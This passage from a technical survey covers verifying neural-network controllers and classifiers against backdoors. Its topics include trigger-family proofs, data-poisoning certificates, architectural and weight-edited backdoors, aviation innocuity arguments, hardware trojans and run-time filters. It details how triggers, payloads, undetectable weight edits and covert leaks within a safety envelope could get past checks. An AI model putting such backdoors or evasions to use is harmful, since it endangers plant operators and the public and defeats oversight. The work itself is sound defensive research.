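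This test can miss a backdoor if the cost is incomplete. If the cost leaves out the driver behind, for example, a payload that affects only that driver doesn't increase it. The test can also miss a backdoor when two actions have the same cost. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side at equal cost, a trigger can determine the side, and the attacker may choose the one where the robot would hit something fragile that the model omits. The lowest possible cost is also hard to compute for most nonlinear plants, so the designer may have to use a lower bound. If that bound is far below the true minimum, even a controller without a backdoor may fail the test.

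The requirement also has to apply to every starting state. A limit on average cost would allow a backdoor that does serious harm on rare occasions, and would have allowed the one in *PNAct*.

### Why only relational properties forbid switching

Lipschitz bounds, global robustness, independence and monotonicity are relational properties, because they compare two inputs or two runs of the same controller. Closeness to a reference and near-optimal performance are not relational, because they compare the controller with an outside standard, and a verifier can check each state or run separately.

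Some properties give a set of acceptable commands for each input, including inputs that carry a trigger. If controller A, which always behaves normally, and controller B, which always delivers the payload, both satisfy such a property, then by the switching argument so does a controller that alternates between them. The property can therefore exclude the backdoor only by rejecting B, which means forbidding the payload even when a controller delivers it openly all the time. It cannot exclude the switching itself. This is also true of a zero tolerance around the reference, which excludes hidden behaviour by requiring the controller to copy the reference exactly. If the reference switches, the copy must switch too.

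Judging whole runs can catch some backdoors, because switching from A to B partway through a run can raise the total cost above the limit even when each controller alone stays below it. Similarly, the two steering controllers crashed the car when a trigger swapped them beside the obstacle. But if the trigger stays on or off for the whole run, either A or B controls the entire run, and the backdoored controller passes.

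Requiring commands to be independent of z gives the opposite result. A and B both pass because neither uses z. The switching controller fails because it gives different commands for two inputs that differ only in z. It fails even if the payload stays within every limit and does not reduce performance.

B passes, so a relational property alone cannot establish that a controller behaves well. A valve controller that always overshoots is independent of z and has a Lipschitz constant of 1.9. The operator also needs tests or a proof about the normal behaviour, and the two kinds of evidence strengthen each other. For example, once a verifier has proved independence from z, testing at one value of z is as good as testing at all of them.

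Controllers without a backdoor also respond differently in different situations. A car should brake when the gap ahead is short, and a robot should stop when it reaches its charger. A relational property therefore has to specify which differences in the input may change the command, and by how much. For the shop robot, these have to include differences in position, because a rule that forbade it to change speed near its charger would exclude the backdoor but also every controller that can dock.

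## Proving that no trigger of a given kind exists

An operator can describe a family of possible triggers, such as every small patch that could appear in a camera image, and use a verifier to try to prove that none of them works. This does not require specifying how the controller should behave, so the operator needs no list of harms or reference controller. But an attacker may use a trigger outside the family.

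### Patches on images

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) gave an early statement of the problem for image classifiers. The trigger is a rectangular patch of a given size that replaces the pixels at the same position in every image. The attacker wants every patched image to get the same target label, and the patch's success rate is the fraction of patched test images that do. Verifying the absence of a backdoor means showing that no patch of that size, whatever its position and pixel values, has a success rate at or above a given threshold θ.

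A single patch therefore has to work on most images. Ordinary robustness checks test one image at a time, and for many images some patch will change the network's answer. A network can fail all of those checks and still have no backdoor in Pham and Sun's sense, because each image may need a different patch.

Their procedure runs in rounds:

1. Draw K images at random from the test set.
2. For each position, let the patch pixels take any values while the rest of each image stays fixed. Enclose the network's possible scores by abstract interpretation, a method of computing with whole ranges of values at once.
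3. Work out what the pixel values would have to satisfy to produce the target label on all K images. If no values do so at any position, the round is safe.
4. If some values might, search for a patch that really fools all K images. A patch that also reaches the success rate θ on the full test set is a counterexample, and the procedure stops.
5. Otherwise, repeat with new images until a sequential test, which checks after every round whether the evidence is sufficient, reaches a decision.

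The proof in each round covers every patch the attacker could choose, but only a sample of the images. Sampling is reasonable here because the definition requires the patch to work on most images.

### Working the numbers

Suppose there is a patch with a success rate of at least 0.9, and K = 5. The patch fools the model on all five images with probability at least 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. At most 41% of rounds can then be safe, so a much higher proportion of safe rounds is evidence that no such patch exists.

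Pham and Sun's example is a network with three layers of ten neurons that recognizes handwritten digits. For the target label 0, the test ended after 95 rounds with the conclusion that no trigger existed. Their stopping rule keeps a running ratio, which starts at 1 and has to fall to about 0.0101. Each safe round multiplies the ratio by 0.952, and any other round multiplies it by 1.034. Reaching 0.0101 takes 95 rounds if all are safe and more if any are not, so every round for label 0 must have been safe. For label 2, the test took 188 rounds, which implies 133 safe rounds and 55 others, so 71% were safe, still far above 41%.

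This evidence is much stronger than the 1% error rates Pham and Sun chose require. If a trigger existed, the probability of even six safe rounds in a row would be under 0.5%. The test takes so long because they set it to distinguish a safe rate of 42% from a safe rate of 40%.

The choice of K is a compromise. With K = 1, some patch will often fool the network on the only image, and few rounds are safe. With a large K, most rounds would be safe even if a trigger existed, so the test needs more rounds.

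### Triggers in honest networks

Pham and Sun ran the full procedure on six networks trained on clean data. With K = 5 and θ = 0.9, it verified three of them for all ten labels and a fourth for nine, taking between half an hour and eight hours per network. When they lowered θ to 0.8, more checks ran out of time. In one small network, the search also found patches that worked at that rate for labels 2 and 5, though nobody had planted them.

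Pham and Sun then trained 45 networks on data in which a fifth of the images had a white square in one corner. The backdoor took hold in 33 networks, meaning that the square worked on at least 80% of images. The search recovered the exact square in all 33, taking 50 seconds on average. They made the search easier by giving it only images on which the square already worked.

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) turns the question of whether a trigger exists into one that standard verifiers can answer. It uses a fixed set of test images, and a trigger may fail on up to k of them. VPN picks an image, a patch position and a target label, then uses a verifier to check whether any pixel values in the patch would produce that label. If so, it tries those values on the other images. If they fail on more than k images, it excludes those values and runs the verifier again. Once it has found k +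 1 images for which no patch can produce any target label, no trigger can exist, because a trigger would have to work on at least one of them.

This argument needs no statistics, but the algorithm can miss a trigger. It excludes one exact combination of pixel values at a time, which leaves infinitely many similar ones, so a search may time out. VPN then treats that position as if the verifier had ruled it out. Its verdict that a network is free of poisoning is therefore a proof only if no search timed out.

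Sun and colleagues report experiments that found triggers, but none that proved a trigger absent. They set k so high that VPN stopped as soon as it found a patch that fooled one image. Even so, the patches it found in two small digit networks with a planted backdoor worked on about 95% to 97% of test images. The same patches worked on 40% to 81% of images in two larger networks that were trained on similarly poisoned data and that the verifier could not have handled directly. In a network that classifies traffic signs, an 85-minute search found a patch that made the network label over 30% of images "turn right".

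VPN also found a trigger in clean networks. One patch made one network classify 57% of images as a "2" and another network classify 68% that way. An attacker who discovers such a patch can use it just like a planted one, so the finding is not a false alarm, but it isn't evidence of sabotage either. Such patches also make θ hard to choose. Both clean networks fail if θ is 0.5, but if θ is 0.9, a network with a planted trigger that works 80% of the time may pass.

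### Small changes shared by every image

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) considers a different family of triggers, which add the same change δ to every image and may alter every pixel by up to ε. For each image and each wrong label, the paper's tool computes a linear function a·δ + b that never exceeds the right label's lead over the wrong one. If all of an image's functions are positive at δ, adding δ cannot fool the network on that image. An optimiser then finds the δ for which the fewest images pass this test, and the share that pass is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

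On a digit network with pixels changed by up to 3% of their range, the method certified 52% of images when the same change had to apply to all of them, compared with 41% when each image could have its own worst change. With a slightly smaller limit on pixel changes, Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 sampled images to conclude, with 90% confidence, that the network would still be right on more than 84.73% of all images under any shared change.

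The method is little use against a small, full-contrast patch. To include one, ε has to cover the whole range from black to white, which also allows changes that replace the entire image. At that ε, the certified accuracies were the same for clean and backdoored networks. Trigger size similarly matters for *CBD* (2023), a detector that guarantees an alarm if the trigger's size and success rate meet a stated condition.

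A trigger does not have to be a fixed change to the input. Pham and Sun can cover an oddly shaped patch by verifying a larger square that contains it, although the tool may then return "unknown". They have no easy way to cover a reflection that looks different in every image. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues more broadly that robustness certificates do not work against physical triggers or semantic ones, which are features that can occur in unaltered inputs.

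### The same definition for a controller

No published work appears to carry Pham and Sun's definition over to controllers, but it is possible to construct a version by analogy. Divide the controller's inputs into x, which the trigger leaves alone, and z, which it sets to a chosen value z\*. The trigger succeeds in a given state if it changes the command by more than a threshold c:

|k(x, z\*) − k(x, z)| > c,

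where z is the value the controller would otherwise have received. The success rate is the fraction of normal operating states in which this happens. The property to prove is that no z\* in a stated set Z has a success rate of θ or more.

The procedure also applies to controllers. The tool draws K states, lets z\* range over Z, and tries to show that no single value succeeds in all of them. This should be much easier than for images, because a trigger that sets one of the cruise-control network's five inputs has only one unknown value, while Pham and Sun's patches had nine pixels and 676 possible positions.

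In the valve example, the controller normally sends −0.5x, but a backdoor makes it send −1.9x when the water temperature reads 60 degrees. The trigger therefore changes the command by 1.4|x|. If a change of more than 0.5 millimetres counts as success, the trigger succeeds whenever the valve is more than 0.36 millimetres from its target. If the normal states are spread evenly between −5 and 5, the trigger succeeds in 93% of them, so a check with θ = 0.9 would reject the controller.

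Now suppose that the backdoor also requires x to be between 4 and 5. Its success rate falls to 10%, and the same check may pass. The operator could lower θ to 0.1, but a trigger that works in 10% of states would work in all five of a round's random states only once in 100,000 rounds. Excluding the backdoor with 99% confidence would therefore take about 460,000 rounds, all of them safe. With K = 1, 44 safe rounds would be enough. But a safe round would then mean that no temperature in Z changes the command by more than c in the sampled state, so the operator would be checking the independence property from the previous section at sampled states, with a tolerance.

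### What the controller version loses

The success rate is the weakest part of the analogy. A patch meant to fool a face scanner has to work on whatever image the camera takes, but an attacker who wants to damage a pump can wait for the right moment, so one vulnerable state may be enough.

Controllers also have no labels to show when a changed output is wrong. A digit with a small patch on it is still the same digit, so a classifier should not change its answer, but a controller may be correct to change its command when its input changes. If z is the driver's set speed, a cruise controller with no backdoor should respond to it in most states, and the check would wrongly report a trigger. The designer has to restrict the family to inputs that ought to matter little, or set c so high that normal responses pass.

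A high threshold lets small changes through, and these can add up. With c at 0.5 metres per second squared, a trigger could add 0.2 to a car's acceleration without counting as a success. If the controller did nothing to correct this, the car would be going 12 metres per second faster after a minute.

Triggers that are ordinary plant states do not fit the definition. The shop robot's backdoor, for example, switches on near its charger while every sensor reading is correct. A tool could give the controller the charger's position when the robot is somewhere else, but a robot without a backdoor would also steer differently if it received the wrong position.

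Some triggers are spread over time. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) deals with controllers trained to compete against an opponent, where a particular sequence of the opponent's moves switches on the backdoor. For a controller with memory, z\* then has to be a series of values, and the verifier has to analyse a linked copy of the network for each step. The verifier also needs a model of which sequences an opponent could produce.

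Finally, a command may look harmless until the plant has responded to it. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the controller moves left or right. Moving left, the normal choice, earns nothing at first but one point at every later step. Moving right, which the trigger causes, earns one point immediately and nothing afterwards. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the previous one's, moving left is worth 99 points in total and moving right is worth 1, yet moving right looks better at the first step.

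A closed-loop proof can handle this by treating z\* like the driver's settings, as a constant that may lie anywhere in Z. The proof then covers every trigger in the family and needs no success rate. But the designer has to specify which outcomes are unacceptable, and describing triggers was attractive because it avoided that.

### Triggers in unused directions

Bharti and colleagues also define a family of triggers specifically for controllers. The numbers that describe a plant often vary together. For example, two thermometers in the same tank should always give nearly the same reading, so a large disagreement between them can serve as a trigger that never occurs by accident. The family contains every change to the observed state that is entirely along directions in which normal states hardly vary.

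Their defence filters the controller's observations. The operator first runs the controller where no attacker can reach it and records the states. A standard calculation finds the directions in which these states vary most. The filter then removes everything else from each observation before the controller receives it. With the two thermometers, this amounts to replacing both readings with their average. A trigger that raises one reading by 10 degrees and lowers the other by 10 disappears. If a trigger raises only one reading by 10 degrees, the average still rises by 5, and the guarantee does not apply.

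The filter can also remove information the controller needs. With unlimited clean data, the guarantee limits the loss in total reward to

L/(1 − γ)² · √v,

where v is the total variance in the removed directions, L is a Lipschitz bound on the controller, and γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 10,000 times L, and the highest possible total reward is 100. If L is 1 and v is one millionth, the controller may lose up to 10 points. If v is one ten-thousandth, the limit is 100 points and the guarantee is empty.

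The backdoor remains in the network, so this protects against a family of triggers but does not prove that the network has none. In one of the two video games that Bharti and colleagues tested on, the trigger was a byte of memory that is always zero in normal play. An operator who knew that could disconnect that input.

### Guarantees about training data

The approaches so far examine or filter a finished network. Other researchers prove limits on what an attacker can achieve by tampering with the training data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) defines training and use together as robust for a given input if the answer stays the same whenever an attacker changes up to R training examples and shifts that input by up to ρ. The changed examples would plant a backdoor, and the shifted input would trigger it.

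One way to limit the effect of altered training examples is to divide the data into, say, 100 parts, train a network on each, and let the networks vote. An attacker who alters ten examples can affect at most ten networks, so an answer that would otherwise lead by more than 20 votes still wins. To limit the effect of the trigger as well, the method adds random noise to the input when the networks are in use, so that a small change to the input can change the vote only slightly.

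Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, trained ensembles of 10,000 networks to recognize digits, each network on a random sample of the data with noise added to the examples. On the easier task of telling a 1 from a 7, over 45% of the answers were both correct and provably unaffected when the attacker could alter 2% of the examples. An earlier method certified no answers at that level of poisoning. However, a program that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, and poisoning could not change its answers.

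This result also covers only small triggers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white reaches the size limit under the measure that Rose and Oprea use. Pham and Sun's white square, on a black background, would be three times the limit.

For very small models, it is possible to calculate the worst data-poisoning attack exactly. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is that attack. The method works for classifiers and for models that output a number, as a controller does. But their experiments use models with a single linear layer, and the result holds only for one random seed and one order of the training examples. With 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that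 it had found the worst attack only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues explain how to include a trigger but do not test this.

Some of this work covers systems that take actions. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies how many poisoned recordings a controller trained on recorded runs can tolerate. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies which software tools a language-model agent will call when an attacker has poisoned 0.5% of its training data.

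A guarantee about training data may be hard to combine with a safety proof. The largest controller in the 2026 tool comparison has about a thousand neurons, and a vote among thousands of networks would be far larger. An operator might have to choose between the guarantee and the proof, or put a simpler verified safeguard around the voting system.

### A supplier who alters the network

These training guarantees all assume that somebody carried out the training as described. A supplier who edits the weights afterwards hasn't poisoned any examples, so the limit on R does not restrict the payload or the trigger. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for some kinds of network, the supplier can make such edits and leave almost no statistical trace.

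A backdoor can also be built into the network's structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys backdoors made of extra connections or operations, which remain even after all the weights are replaced. In one experiment it describes, researchers reset a network's weights and retrained it on clean data. The structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in the weights fell below 2%. In a user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added part of this kind. Retraining a purchased network on trusted data is therefore not enough to rule out a backdoor if the buyer keeps the supplier's design.

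Pham and Sun's procedure analyses the function the finished network computes, so it doesn't matter whether a patch works because of poisoned data, edited weights or an added connection. But the verifier must support every operation in the network, and the trigger must belong to the family being checked.

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) suggests a way to make guarantees about training useful to a buyer. The buyer would prescribe the training exactly, and the supplier would prove cryptographically that it had followed the instructions. If the buyer also chose the network's structure, the supplier could no longer add a hidden part or edit the weights, and a certificate against poisoned data would apply to the delivered network. When the paper appeared, however, cryptographic proofs could not efficiently verify even a neural network's output, let alone its training.

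## Bounding the harm any compliant controller could do

An operator who cannot prove that a controller has no backdoor may still be able to prove that a backdoor could do little harm. The proof must show that nothing the specification allows the controller to do would cause much harm, so it does not require a list of triggers or payloads. Aviation engineers call this kind of property innocuity.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

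In 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, brought experts together to look for a small set of properties that would justify approving a product for use on an aircraft, whatever technology it used. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out the three they chose:

- Intent: the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what its stakeholders need.
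- Correctness: the product does what the record describes, in all known normal and abnormal conditions.
- Innocuity: this covers "any part of the implementation that is not required by the defined intended behavior". Such a part must have "no unacceptable impact".

An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, in which engineers identify how the product could fail and how serious each failure would be.

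Holloway gives two reasons for allowing unrequired parts. Manufacturers often reuse an existing component and need only some of its functions. Design decisions also create requirements that nobody can trace back to the original needs, and engineers have to check that these do no damage. A backdoor is also an unrequired part, but one that somebody added to do harm. Innocuity allows it to remain only if it cannot do anything unacceptable.

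Suppose a backdoor wears out a valve's motor. If the safety assessment covers motor wear, the product lacks innocuity. If nobody thought of motor wear, the record of what the owner needs is incomplete, and the product lacks intent. Either way the product should not pass, but somebody has to notice the problem. Holloway lists two assumptions that an applicant must state but need not justify: that stakeholders know enough to express what they need, and that the three properties do not cover how to carry out the safety assessment. Listing every harm that matters therefore remains difficult.

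The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the properties are too abstract to be a complete certification method without refinement. Daw and Holloway (2025) reply in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the abstraction leaves room for new technology, and they list five case studies of systems that use machine learning.

### Why a network has no removable extra part

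In ordinary software, engineers can read the program to find code that no requirement calls for. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes how they link each requirement to specific lines of code, which also shows whether any lines have no requirement. They can also run tests based on the requirements and record which lines the tests execute.

Someone could add a line to a conventional valve program that makes the valve overshoot when the water temperature reads 60 degrees. Tracing the code to its requirements should expose the line, because it corresponds to none of them. Measuring test coverage should also expose it, because the tests would probably never execute it.

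If the same backdoor is in a neural network, it may be spread across weights that also produce the normal commands. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that engineers cannot directly trace such weights to requirements. Coverage measures which parts of the network have run during testing. Every input uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, and one test at 20 degrees would count as covering the behaviour at 60. Cofer (2023) concludes that coverage measurements cannot detect unintended behaviour in a network.

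### The FAA's runway-alignment report

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, try to argue for innocuity without sorting the network into parts. The FAA sponsored this research report and published it in July 2026, but it is not FAA policy. The report considers a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and each wing feed three separate units. In each unit, a network uses an image reduced to 8 by 16 pixels to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A flight management computer combines the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Because a failure could be catastrophic, the report assumes aviation's most demanding assurance level.

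The argument for innocuity is a proof by contradiction:

1. The safety assessment identifies every failure condition, meaning anything the network component could do that might contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. For each failure condition, there is a requirement that prevents the harm, either on the component or on the equipment that receives its output.
3. If some part of the network could still have an unacceptable impact, it would have to act through a failure condition that the assessment had missed or that no requirement dealt with. By steps 1 and 2, there are none.

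An applicant therefore has to provide evidence that the list of failure conditions is complete and that every item on it has a remedy. Paul and colleagues do not prescribe how to do this, and they acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for a real-world system.

The component must also meet the requirements, since a requirement it violates prevents nothing. This makes one case study that Daw and Holloway describe look rather odd, because engineers established innocuity for a network that monitors an aircraft battery although they could not fully demonstrate its correctness. Under the runway report's argument, innocuity would remain unproven wherever it depended on a requirement that the network might not meet.

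Paul and colleagues define failure conditions broadly enough to include a backdoor's payload. Any network can give a wrong answer to an unfamiliar image. They count a wrong answer, whatever its cause, as a failure condition if it could contribute to an accident, even when the network is working as well as anyone could expect.

It does make a difference to the remedy. A unit cannot tell that its own estimate is wrong, so the report gives this job to the flight management computer, which must announce a failure if all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This is a reasonable way to catch independent errors. But suppose that the three units run copies of the same network and that an attacker's trigger is a mark on the runway, visible to all three cameras. The networks could then agree on the same wrong position, and the computer would announce nothing. Networks from three unconnected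 suppliers would make this attack harder. (The report offers the check only as a simple illustration.)

The report mentions malice in two places. Its argument for intent requires training data free of malicious examples, and one of its requirements calls for training on all "known non-adversarial" variations in the input. It doesn't discuss a supplier who edits the finished network, or an attacker who changes a command after the network has sent it. Its two examples of failure conditions in the network itself are poor robustness to common disturbances, such as image noise, and inputs unlike the training data.

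### Trojans in the unspecified behaviour of chips

Chip designers encountered a similar problem earlier. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that an engineer, a design tool or a manufacturer might insert. Most wires are idle much of the time, so designers rarely specify what every wire should carry in every clock cycle, and a trojan can use a wire when nobody is checking it.

*Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots* (Fern and Cheng, 2019) presents a method for finding such opportunities. Designers commonly test a chip in simulation against a set of assertions, which are rules of the form "if A happens, B must follow". The method checks the simulation records to see whether any assertion was checking a given signal at each tick. It then lists the conditions under which none was.

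Each condition on the list belongs to one of these categories:

- Missing check: the signal matters to the chip's normal work, so the designers need to add an assertion.
- Malicious behaviour: the signal has no job to do under this condition, but a trojan uses it to leak information.
- Harmless freedom: the signal has no job to do and carries nothing of interest.

Most conditions are harmless, so a formal tool tries to prove them harmless, and engineers inspect by hand only the ones it cannot. An output is harmless if it is stuck at one value or keeps its previous value for as long as the condition lasts. An input or internal signal is harmless if changing it cannot change any output.

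Fern and Cheng demonstrate the method on a queue, a circuit that stores up to 16 values and releases them in order of arrival. To read a value, another part of the chip has to turn on two signals, "select" and "enable". An assertion checks the queue's output after every read, provided the queue is not empty. The search found four conditions under which nothing checked the output:

| Condition | Result for the original queue |
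|---|---|
| Select is off | Harmless |
| The queue is being reset and select is on | Harmless |
| Select is on but enable is off | Harmless |
| Both are on but the queue is empty | Dangerous |

The last result was a surprise, because nothing should be read from an empty queue. The formal tool's example showed a write at the same moment as the read. The queue should have passed the new value straight to its output, but it produced meaningless data instead. The designers had overlooked this case in both the circuit and the tests, so the search had found both a bug and a missing check.

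Fern and Cheng then added a trojan that connected the queue's input directly to its output whenever select was on and enable was off. Anyone watching the output could see data that should still have been inside the queue. No assertion applied at those moments, so none could fail. When they repeated the analysis, the tool flagged several conditions as dangerous, and the example it gave included the trojan's trigger.

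Fern and Cheng also analysed a bus, the shared wiring through which parts of a chip communicate, using 48 assertions provided by the chip designer ARM. The analysis took about five seconds and found 31 unchecked conditions. Of these, 27 were harmless, two were false alarms, and two revealed that an output could change during a reset. They then planted a trojan that passed secret messages through unused bits of a register. The chip still satisfied all 48 assertions, but the analysis exposed the signals that carried the messages.

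A condition that never comes up in simulation will not appear on the list, so the method depends on good tests. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (Dai and Yavuz, 2021) avoids this dependence for circuits with a limited number of internal states. One of its examples is an audio-compression circuit that records its current stage in three bits. Three bits can hold eight values, but the circuit uses only six. An attacker could physically force the circuit into one of the other two and use that value as a trigger.

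The tool explores every input sequence up to a length sufficient to reach every state the circuit can normally enter. It then looks for transitions back from the unreachable states and checks whether the circuit behaves differently afterwards. This requires knowing that length in advance.

### What would have to change for continuous states

A tool can check eight register values one at a time, but a valve has infinitely many positions, so a simulation-based search could easily miss a small region between the positions it sampled. The list of unchecked conditions would have to consist of whole regions of states and inputs, with enclosures like those in reachability proofs to ensure that nothing falls between them.

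Even then, the search might find no state in which the controller is entirely unchecked, because a safety envelope restricts the command in every state it covers. The attacker's freedom comes from the range of commands the envelope permits in each state.

The test for harmlessness would also have to change. A chip can ignore an idle wire, but a plant responds to every command, including a command to do nothing. For example, holding a valve in its last position isn't harmless if the pressure is rising. Effects can accumulate too, because each command changes the state in which the next one acts, so the designer needs to measure the cumulative harm over a run.

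### The worst a compliant controller could do

Let h(x, u) be the harm done by sending command u in state x, such as fuel wasted or wear on a motor. It is never negative. Imagine that an attacker chooses every command and has to obey only one rule, that u is in the envelope C(x). Let J(x) be the greatest total harm the attacker can do from state x. After one command, the attacker faces the same problem from the next state, f(x, u), so

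J(x) = max over u in C(x) of [h(x, u) + J(f(x, u))].

A compliant controller with a backdoor still chooses its commands from C(x), so it cannot do more harm than J(x), whatever its trigger and payload.

For the valve, the verified condition is |x + u| ≤ 0.9|x|. Let the harm be |u|, the distance the motor travels. The calculation is short:

1. If the valve starts twice as far away, every permitted movement is twice as long. J(x) must therefore equal k|x| for some number k.
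2. Take a positive x. The attacker can move the valve anywhere from 0.9x to −0.9x.
3. Moving it to −0.9x takes 1.9x of travel, the most that any command allows. It also leaves the valve as far from the target as the condition permits, which is best for doing harm later. No other move can be worse.
4. The total is then 1.9x now and 0.9kx later, so k = 1.9 + 0.9k, which gives k = 19.

So J(x) = 19|x|, which is 95 millimetres when starting from x = 5. The overshooting payload in the earlier sections made the motor travel exactly this far, and no other payload can make it travel farther.

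Step 1 assumes that the total is finite, but a direct check removes the assumption. For every permitted u, |u| is at most 1.9|x| and |x + u| is at most 0.9|x|, so

|u| + 19|x + u| ≤ 1.9|x| + 17.1|x| = 19|x|.

Each movement therefore uses up at least its own length from a budget that starts at 19|x|. The same method works for other plants. If a function W is never negative and satisfies

h(x, u) + W(f(x, u)) ≤ W(x) for every u in C(x),

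then the total harm from x is at most W(x). The designer does not have to find J exactly, because any such W gives an upper limit.

This condition tests every permitted command and doesn't involve the network, whereas the similar near-optimality condition in the section on reference controllers tests only the command that one particular network sends. A designer can therefore do the calculation before anyone trains a network, and it remains valid after every update that keeps the network within the envelope.

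If we also require that x never change sign, the valve cannot cross its target. From a positive x, the attacker can move the valve only to positions between 0 and 0.9x. The motor never reverses, so it travels at most the starting distance, and J(x) falls to |x|, or 5 millimetres. The controller may still have a backdoor, but no trigger can make the motor travel further than it would in normal use.

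A trigger can still make the valve slow. To measure this, let the harm at each step be |x|, the remaining distance. The normal controller halves the distance each time, so from 5 millimetres its total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10. The attacker's worst choice is to leave 90% of the distance at every step, for a total of 50, with or without the rule about signs. The designer can reduce this by requiring faster progress. The table shows the worst harm from x = 5 for different limits on the share of the distance that may remain after a step:

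| Share that may remain | Motor travel | Motor travel, no sign change | Total of remaining distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

With a limit of 0.5 and no change of sign, a backdoor can do no worse than the normal controller on either measure. But the controller can then never close the valve more gently than this, even when there is a good reason to.

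These totals are for a single move. If the valve receives 100 new targets a day, each 5 millimetres from the last, the worst daily travel is 9.5 metres under the original condition and 0.5 metres with the rule about signs. For a plant that never settles, the total may be infinite, and the designer has to limit the harm per hour or per day instead.

For larger plants, calculating J on a grid of states soon becomes impractical because the grid is too large, as it was for the Lipschitz bounds. The designer could instead use a reachability tool, replacing the network with "any command in C(x)" and adding a harm counter to the state. The tool would no longer have to analyse a network, but the reachable set would be much larger, and the resulting upper limit on the harm might be too high to be useful.

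### Enforcing the envelope at run time

A proof that the network stays within the envelope applies only to the inputs, settings and software it covers. A run-time filter can handle many of the cases the proof leaves out. This small trusted program checks every command before it reaches the plant and replaces any outside C(x) with one inside it. Daw and Holloway mention an aircraft collision-avoidance system for which engineers combined formal verification of the network with safety nets of this general kind.

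For the valve with the sign rule, a filter could replace each forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. If a trigger makes the network send −9.5 when the valve is at 5, the filter sends −5 instead, and the valve goes straight to its target. If the network sends 0 at that position, the filter sends −0.5. The 5-millimetre limit then holds for any network, even an unverified one, and for a trigger in any input that only the network reads.

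The filter has to come after everything that could alter a command. In Younesi and colleagues' robot, a filter placed before the added network would have checked the wrong wheel speeds. The filter also needs measurements of the state, so it should have sensors that an attacker cannot tamper with.

Even without tampering, the measured position m can be wrong by 0.05 millimetres, so it may not show which side of the target the valve is on when the valve is very close. An attacker could use this to move the valve back and forth forever. The designer can prevent this by making the filter stop the motor whenever |m| is 0.1 millimetres or less, and otherwise let the valve move toward the target by at most |m| − 0.05 millimetres. The valve then never crosses the target, and the motor still travels no more than 5 millimetres in total. However, the valve may stop up to 0.15 millimetres from the target.

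The possible harm also depends on how the filter responds to a forbidden command. Some filters might respond with an emergency stop, which would let an attacker stop the plant at will by sending forbidden commands. The designer has to include the harm from such stops in the bound.

### What a filter costs

A filter does not reduce performance if a good controller never needs a command outside the envelope. The normal valve controller always sends −0.5x, which the filter passes unchanged. But suppose closing the valve too fast can cause a damaging pressure surge, so the designer limits each movement to 1 millimetre. Starting from 5 millimetres, the normal controller would then take five steps instead of four to cover 90% of the distance.

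The downside can be much greater for a car. Suppose a filter limits the car's braking to 2 metres per second squared while the gap to the car in front is long. This protects the driver behind from needless hard braking. With the same 40-metre gap and reaction time as in the earlier example, if the filtered car brakes at 2 and the driver behind responds by braking at 3 until the speeds match, the two cars never get closer than about 33 metres.

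However, a network with a camera might detect a pedestrian in the long gap. From 30 metres per second, the car would stop in 75 metres if it braked at 6 metres per second squared, but it would need 225 metres at the filter's limit of 2. The designer could let the filter allow hard braking for pedestrians, but the filter would then need a trustworthy way to detect them. That would probably be another neural network, which could have its own backdoor.

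### Errors in the plant model and the harm measure

The limit on harm also depends on the model of the plant. Suppose the motor moves the valve 10% further than commanded. The original condition permits the command −1.9x, which now moves the valve by −2.09x and leaves it at −1.09x, further from the target than before. If a trigger makes the controller do this at every step, the distance grows by 9% each time. The 95-millimetre limit no longer holds, and in the model the distance can grow indefinitely. Tests of normal operation would give little warning, because without the trigger the controller would still settle, slightly faster than before.

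The rule about signs makes the valve much less sensitive to this error. The largest permitted command is then −x, which overshoots the target by only a tenth of the distance, and the motor can travel at most about 6.1 millimetres. When calculating J, a designer who is unsure of the motor's strength can also let the attacker choose it, within a stated range.

An incomplete measure of harm is harder to fix. J limits only what h counts, so it has the same weakness as any other list of harms. If h counts the motor's travel but not pressure surges, a backdoor that slams the valve shut in one step gets the best possible score. The filter described above would also slam the valve shut whenever it replaced an overshooting command with −x.

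Some harms, such as leaking information, can't be measured as a sum. Fern and Cheng's trojans leaked information, and a controller could too, by varying its commands slightly within the envelope to encode a secret for anyone who can watch the plant. Each command might be harmless on its own, and the motor might travel no further than usual. To rule out the leak, the designer would need a property that compares runs with different secrets, such as noninterference.

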